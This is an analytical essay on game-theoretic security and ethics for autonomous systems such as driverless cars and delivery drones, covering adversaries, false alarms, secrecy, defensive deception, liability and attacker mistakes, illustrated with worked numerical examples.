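Suppose each player gives the other's payoff a weight of w. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 4 + 4w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperation is a best response when w is at least 1/4. If the other defects, defecting is worth 2 + 2w and cooperating is worth 5w, so defection is a best response when w is at most 2/3. Between these limits, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Hirota calls this range the *fragile cooperation band* because players who cooperate would switch to defecting if each expected the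 other to defect.

The attacker gains the difference between what the players would earn by cooperating and what they earn after cooperation collapses. In each period it can cause a collapse, spend resources to keep the players in the fragile band, or leave them alone. It can cause only one collapse, so it may prefer to wait until cooperation is worth more.

In Hirota's worked example, a collapse now destroys 4 units of value, but cooperation may become more productive, and a collapse would then destroy 5. The attacker gives up 0.2 to cause a collapse while the players are in the fragile band, and 0.1 per period to keep them there. If it leaves them alone, their regard for each other rises above the band, and it must then give up 0.4 to cause a collapse. The attacker values a payoff one period later at 95% of the same payoff now. The table shows the attacker's best strategy when the players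 start in the band.

| Chance per period that cooperation becomes more productive | Attacker's best strategy | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Cause a collapse at once | 3.80 |
| 33% | Leave the players alone and return when cooperation is worth more | 3.97 |
| 75% | Pay to keep them in the band until cooperation is worth more | 4.35 |

The attacker spends resources to keep the system fragile only if the chance is above about 53%. The paper thus proves that an attacker who wants to do the most damage may have a reason to keep a system working, and gives the conditions for this.

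The result depends on the assumption that a collapse begins with a public signal to defect, which both players follow if defecting is a best response to the other's defection. Real people might ignore the signal. Hirota also idealises the attacker to isolate one motive, and does not present it as a description of an actual organisation. A social media company that profits from continual arguments might behave similarly without wanting a collapse, so its behaviour alone would not reveal its motive.

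The structural adversary would change the four payoffs to make the players easier to manipulate. Hirota proposes this as a research programme, which he calls *adversarial mechanism design*, but proves nothing about how such an attacker would act. *The Game Changer Problem* has complete theorems about an outsider who also edits payoffs, but that outsider wants a single predictable equilibrium. Hirota's structural adversary would want to preserve two equilibria, so that it could later push the players from the good one to the bad one.

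The thresholds already show that changing a rule to make players more vulnerable can also reduce the damage from a collapse, which is one difficulty a theory of this attacker would have to resolve. If the attacker raised the payoff for mutual defection from 2 to 3, the upper limit of the fragile band would rise from 2/3 to 3/2, so the players would stay vulnerable even if they cared about each other more than about themselves. But a collapse would destroy only 2 units of value instead of 4.

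## Using the models to design robust and ethical systems

Someone must set the payoffs before a designer can solve any of these games. The payoffs determine how much weight each harm to people gets, so choosing them is an ethical decision as well as a technical one. The designer faces similar decisions about what to keep secret, whether the system may deceive, and who bears the losses when it fails.

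### Whose harm counts

In Osório and Pinto's model, the driverless car gives the malicious pedestrian's interests no weight. They argue that if the car counted the pleasure he takes in hurting people, its decisions would depend on an arbitrary number. It would also have to count the passengers' satisfaction at seeing him punished, and such judgements belong to the courts.

This is a good reason to ignore the attacker's gains, but a weaker reason to ignore his injuries. The distinction makes no difference if the car cannot recognise malice, because it must then treat every pedestrian as honest. Suppose a better car could estimate the probability of malice and gave no weight to injuries to malicious people. In the earlier example, swerving causes an expected harm of 0.25 and staying on the road causes 0.5, so the car would stay on the road once it estimated the probability of malice at 50%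 or more. At that threshold, half of the people it endangered would be honest, and the others would risk death for an offence that no court would punish so severely. Counting every injury in full and deterring attackers by other means is more defensible.

Weighting some lives more than others also affects security. Osório and Pinto open with an example in which a young pedestrian's life is worth more than an elderly passenger's. A car with these weights swerves in more situations when its passenger is old, so the people whose lives count for less are also easier to attack.

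### Who pays for suspicion

Treating every anomaly as hostile can harm honest users. Suppose a driverless taxi service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are hostile, and refuses every request that its detector flags. If the detector flags 80% of hostile requests and 5% of honest ones, the service refuses 80 hostile requests and about 5,000 honest ones.

False alarms may be concentrated among certain customers. Suppose a tenth of the requests come from a district where tall buildings distort GPS signals, and the false-alarm rate is 23% there and 3% elsewhere. The average rate is 5%, but customers in that district receive nearly half of the mistaken refusals.

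The operator may not notice when its service wrongly refuses a customer, because it loses only a fare. If a wrong refusal is a loss of 1 and accepting an attacker is a loss of 10, as in the GPS example, the service should refuse any request that is more than 9% likely to be hostile. If counting the stranded customer's trouble raises the loss from a wrong refusal to 5, the threshold rises to 33%. A quick second check, such as asking the customer to confirm their location, may be better than either refusing or accepting.

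*The Doctrine of Cyber Effect* (Zhu, 2023) describes the same problem with honeypots. An employee who opens a decoy out of curiosity may lose access to the network as a suspected insider threat. Experts know how to avoid decoys, so inexperienced users bear most of this risk.

### Secret rules and public ones

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a security system should remain secure even if the enemy learns its design. This principle should apply to autonomous systems mainly because their rules are hard to keep secret for long. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding flaws before an attacker does.

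Defenders of secrecy reply that it can make attacks slower and less attractive without making the system's decisions worse for honest people. Osório and Pinto cite Swire's (2004) argument that the value of secrecy depends on how easily an attacker can experiment. A hacker can probe the same program repeatedly with almost no effort, whereas each attack on a physical target uses up resources and gives the target a chance to adapt. Driverless cars fall in between, because trying to force one off the road is dangerous, but anyone can safely find out whether it stops for pedestrians.

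A designer who randomises can publish the rule, including its probabilities, as long as the next draw stays hidden from the attacker, as in the checking game. The draw is like a cryptographic key because it is easy to replace and past draws do not reveal the next one.

*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that has chosen the locations of the airport police's road checkpoints since August 2007 and the routes of their dog patrols since November 2007. ARMOR solves a Stackelberg game in which several types of attacker may know how often the police check each road, but not where they will be on a given day. In a small example from the paper, committing to an even mix of two actions raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3.5.

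People harmed by a system also need an explanation. Zhu imagines an automated Covid test whose false positive makes someone miss an important business meeting. Whether the developer acted ethically depends partly on whether the instructions stated how often the test is wrong. A vehicle manufacturer could likewise publish false-alarm rates without revealing exactly what sets off an alarm.

Explaining a single decision is harder, because the explanation may reveal the threshold an attacker needs. The manufacturer could give the full record to a court or accident investigator and a less detailed account to the public. If the system randomises, the record should include its random draws, so an investigator can check them against the stated probabilities. Otherwise the manufacturer could blame any bad decision on chance.

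### Influencing people without hiding the policy

Some researchers make a driverless car unpredictable so that human drivers do not learn to take advantage of it. In *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025) point out that this can be criticised as strategic dishonesty. They propose instead that the car publicly commit to a signalling policy. At a junction, the car intends either to go or to wait, and it can nudge forward as a signal. A human driver then decides whether to drive on or proceed cautiously.

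| | Car goes | Car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver drives on | −r | 1 |
| Driver is cautious | 0 | −1 |

The table shows the driver's payoffs. Suppose r is 4 and the car goes in 20% of encounters. Without a signal, the driver does better by driving on. If the car nudges whenever it intends to go, and never otherwise, the driver is cautious in those 20%. If it also nudges half of the times it intends to wait, the probability that it will go after a nudge is 1/3. This is just enough to make caution worthwhile, so the driver can be cautious in 60% of encounters.

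The driver knows how often the car bluffs, so the policy is transparent. But the bluffs do not prevent any collisions in this example, because the honest signal already makes the driver cautious whenever the car goes. They also reduce the driver's expected payoff from 0.8 to 0, the same as with no signal. The bluffs look useful only because Peng and colleagues' model rewards the car for the driver's caution whatever the car intends. They might be justified if this caution protected somebody else, such as a cyclist.

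Drivers may also distrust the signal. Peng and colleagues represent trust as the weight a driver gives to the signal rather than to their prior belief, and prove that no signal works when trust is below a threshold, which is about 17% in this example. Their method produced no collisions in simulation, but it assumes the car knows how much each driver trusts the signal.

### When a defender may deceive

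Immanuel Kant held that lying is always wrong, even to protect a victim from an attacker. A strict consequentialist would allow any deception that made the system safer overall. Zhu combines the two views by using moral rules to exclude some of the defender's options, then choosing among the rest by their consequences. The following table applies his five principles to a sensor that a vehicle's designer hides from attackers.

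| Principle | General requirement | Hidden sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | Sincerely aim to protect the network and its users | Use the sensor for navigation, not to spy on passers-by |
| Deontology | Deceive only if there is no alternative | First try adding or protecting ordinary sensors |
| No harm | Do not harm legitimate users | Make sure the sensor is safe for mechanics and rescuers who do not know about it |
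| Transparency | Tell all users that the system uses deception | Announce that some vehicles carry undisclosed sensors |
| Fairness | Consider every type of user, as if you might be any of them | Choose a policy that owners and bystanders could both accept |

A hidden sensor satisfies the no-harm principle more easily than a honeypot, because honest people cannot fall into it by mistake. But the hidden sensor in the jamming game is difficult to reconcile with transparency, because it is a *covert* deception, meaning that users do not know about it at all. Zhu rejects covert deception but accepts *overt* deception, in which users know that decoys exist and how common they are, but not where they are.

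Announcing the sensor gives attackers a reason to prepare for it, but it may also deter them. Suppose diverting a drone is worth 1 to an attacker, while an attempt on a drone with a hidden sensor fails and brings a penalty of 5. If the operator announces that one drone in five has such a sensor, an attack has an expected payoff of −0.2, so the attacker should stay away. If the operator says nothing, an attacker who doesn't know about the sensors will attack, and four attempts in five will succeed. If only one drone in ten had a hidden sensor, the announcement would not deter attackers, because an attack would still be worth 0.4 on average.

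Zhu also expresses the doctrine as an optimisation problem. The defender chooses the policy π with the lowest risk from a set of morally permitted policies, subject to two conditions for every type of user τ:

U_τ(a, m, π) ≥ U_τ(a′, m, π) for every other action a′, and

U_τ(a, m, π) ≥ the lowest payoff at which that user would still take part.

Here m is the message the user receives and a is the user's response. The first condition means that users respond in their own interest, and the second represents their consent.

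This idea of consent suits websites better than workplaces or streets, because employees can rarely refuse to use the company's network and pedestrians cannot avoid all driverless cars. The no-harm principle is also hard to satisfy literally, since almost any honeypot will eventually trap an honest user. Zhu acknowledges that sometimes no policy may meet all the conditions, and suggests looking for a compromise between morality and function.

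### How liability changes behaviour

The law can change the payoffs after the designer has chosen a rule. Di, Chen and Talley (2020) model this as a three-level game in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*.

1. A lawmaker chooses k, the standard of care for human drivers divided by the standard for driverless cars.
2. A manufacturer chooses how careful its cars will be by installing better or worse sensors.
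3. Human drivers choose how careful to be when they meet one of these cars.

The manufacturer weighs the price of sensors against its share of crash losses, and drivers weigh the effort of being careful against theirs. If the car's level of care is c_A and the driver's is c_H, the driver's share of the loss from a crash between them is

k c_A / (k c_A + c_H).

If the car is twice as careful as the driver, the driver pays 29% of the loss when k is 0.2, 67% when k is 1, and 91% when k is 5.

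In the numerical examples, people drive less carefully around driverless cars than around human drivers, and they usually take even less care when the manufacturer makes its cars more careful. Economists call this *moral hazard*. It is a milder form of exploiting a cautious rule, since these drivers save effort without wanting to hurt anyone. In the base case, total crashes still fall as driverless cars become more common.

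A k of 0.2 leads the manufacturer to make very careful cars, but drivers then take little care. A k of 5 makes drivers more careful and the cars less so. The k that minimises social cost, a weighted sum of crash losses and spending on precautions, falls as driverless cars become more common, and drops below 1 once they make up more than half of the traffic.

Di and colleagues also consider a market in which fear of crashes reduces sales. Driverless cars make up 36% of vehicles when k is 0.2, 32% when the lawmaker minimises social cost, and 28% when k is 5. The strictest rule for the manufacturer, with k at 0.2, produces the fewest crashes, but its social cost is slightly above the minimum. A lawmaker therefore has to decide how many extra crashes to accept in return for cheaper precautions.

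A safety measure can also weaken the incentive to be careful. In one example, giving driverless cars their own lanes prevents crashes with human drivers, so the manufacturer installs cheaper sensors. This raises the total crash rate when driverless cars make up less than about 60% of traffic.

These figures illustrate the model and do not predict real crash rates. The model includes only one manufacturer and assumes that drivers can always recognise its cars. Di and colleagues also make an arithmetical error in the calibration. They give the human crash rate as 0.08, but 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents is a rate of about 0.008.

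The model also leaves out deliberate attackers. A low k would help such attackers, because a driver who forces a cautious car into a crash would pay only a small share of the loss. Courts would need to treat deliberate exploitation separately from ordinary carelessness.

### Attackers who make mistakes

Most of the games in the earlier sections assume that the attacker finds the best response to the defence. Little evidence from the field shows whether real attackers do. Pita and colleagues report that the airport police were very positive about ARMOR after a six-month trial, but their approval does not show that ARMOR prevented attacks. Pita and colleagues guarantee only that the schedule makes the best use of the available officers, provided the payoffs in the model are accurate.

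The survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) notes that poachers attack often and do little surveillance beforehand. Their mistakes therefore matter more, and defenders have more attacks to learn from.

PAWS is a program that predicts where poachers will set snares. Gholami, Ford and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test*, ran two rounds of tests in Uganda because nobody had tested earlier models extensively in the field. According to Save the Elephants' *PAWS anti-poaching AI predicts where illegal hunters will show up next*, the program divided a park of about 2,000 square kilometres into one-kilometre squares and used a decade of records to estimate the risk in each. For six months, rangers patrolled a mix of high-risk and low-risk routes without knowing which were which, and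 they found more snares where the program predicted more risk. This shows that poachers are partly predictable, but the tests did not examine whether they respond optimally to patrols.

In an experiment in *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games* (2023), 94 participants each played a poacher in two games of 100 rounds. In each round, the participant and a ranger chose a site at the same time. Participants gained a point for catching a rhino without being caught, lost one if the ranger caught them, and received 10 cents per point. They were more likely to return to the same site after scoring 0 or 1 than after being caught. A ranger who knows this can predict some of their moves, though real poachers, who risk prison, may behave differently.

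Researchers model attackers who make mistakes in several ways. In a *quantal response* model, the attacker favours better options but does not always choose the best one, like the virtual attacker used to train robots. The probability of each option is proportional to exp(λU), where U is its payoff, so a larger λ means fewer mistakes. The US Coast Guard has used a patrol-planning system based on this model, according to *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022). *Anchoring Theory in Sequential Stackelberg Games* (2019) covers a different mistake, *anchoring*, in which an attacker who has seen little of the defence may assume that the defender's options are closer to equally likely than they are.

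The checking game shows what a defender can gain from these models. The table compares the expected loss of a vehicle that follows the equilibrium strategy, checking the camera 40% of the time, with that of a vehicle that checks it 31% of the time. The anchored attacker believes the probabilities are halfway between the true ones and an even split.

| Attacker | Camera checked 40% | Camera checked 31% |
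|---|---|---|
| Always finds the best response | 2.40 | 2.76 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.2 | 2.40 | 2.35 |
| Anchored | 2.40 | 1.86 |

The equilibrium strategy gives the same result against all three attackers. The alternative is much better against the anchored attacker, who wrongly expects the GPS to be the easier target, but hardly better against the quantal attacker and worse against one who understands the defence.

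A robust approach limits this risk by capping the expected loss against an attacker who plays the best response. If the designer sets the cap at 2.5, the vehicle has to check the camera at least 37.5% of the time. At exactly 37.5%, its loss against the anchored attacker is 2.25. The designer gives up some of the possible gain to protect the vehicle if the behavioural model is wrong or attackers learn from their mistakes.

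### A design procedure

A designer can bring these choices together in five steps. Take a company that delivers parcels by drone.

1. **List the attack points.** These include the sensors, the internal network, messages from other machines, the rule and its training data. The company should record which sensors a single attack can reach.
2. **Bound the attacker.** The company should state limits that others can check, such as one transmitter and no access to the internal network, and give a reason for each. Limits that are too loose also do harm, because training against an overly strong attacker can make a system worse when nobody attacks.
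3. **Solve the game.** The company should use the simplest model that fits, then solve it again with other priors and with payoffs that reflect other people's interests. If the best rule changes, the company has to justify its choice of payoffs to the people affected.
4. **Test against attackers outside the model.** These should include attackers with one more transmitter, a different goal or more patience, and attackers who make mistakes. Human testers should try to break the system too. The company needs to know whether performance falls gradually or collapses just beyond the assumed limits.
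5. **Audit who bears the remaining risk.** The company should count the expected harm to each group separately, because a total can hide who suffers it.

Suppose the drones make an emergency landing whenever their detector reports spoofing. The company can choose a sensitive detector, which flags 80% of attacks and 5% of normal flights, or a less sensitive one, which flags 50% and 1%. Attackers target 100 flights in a million and steal the drone if the detector misses the attack. One in 10,000 emergency landings injures somebody on the ground.

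| Per million flights | Sensitive detector | Less sensitive detector |
|---|---|---|
| Drones stolen | 20 | 50 |
| Needless emergency landings | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| People injured by these landings | 5 | 1 |

A company that counts only stolen drones will choose the sensitive detector. That detector saves 30 drones, but four more people are injured, and they may not be customers. If the company had to compensate them in full, its payoffs would include their injuries, and it would have a reason to choose the less sensitive detector or find safer places to land.
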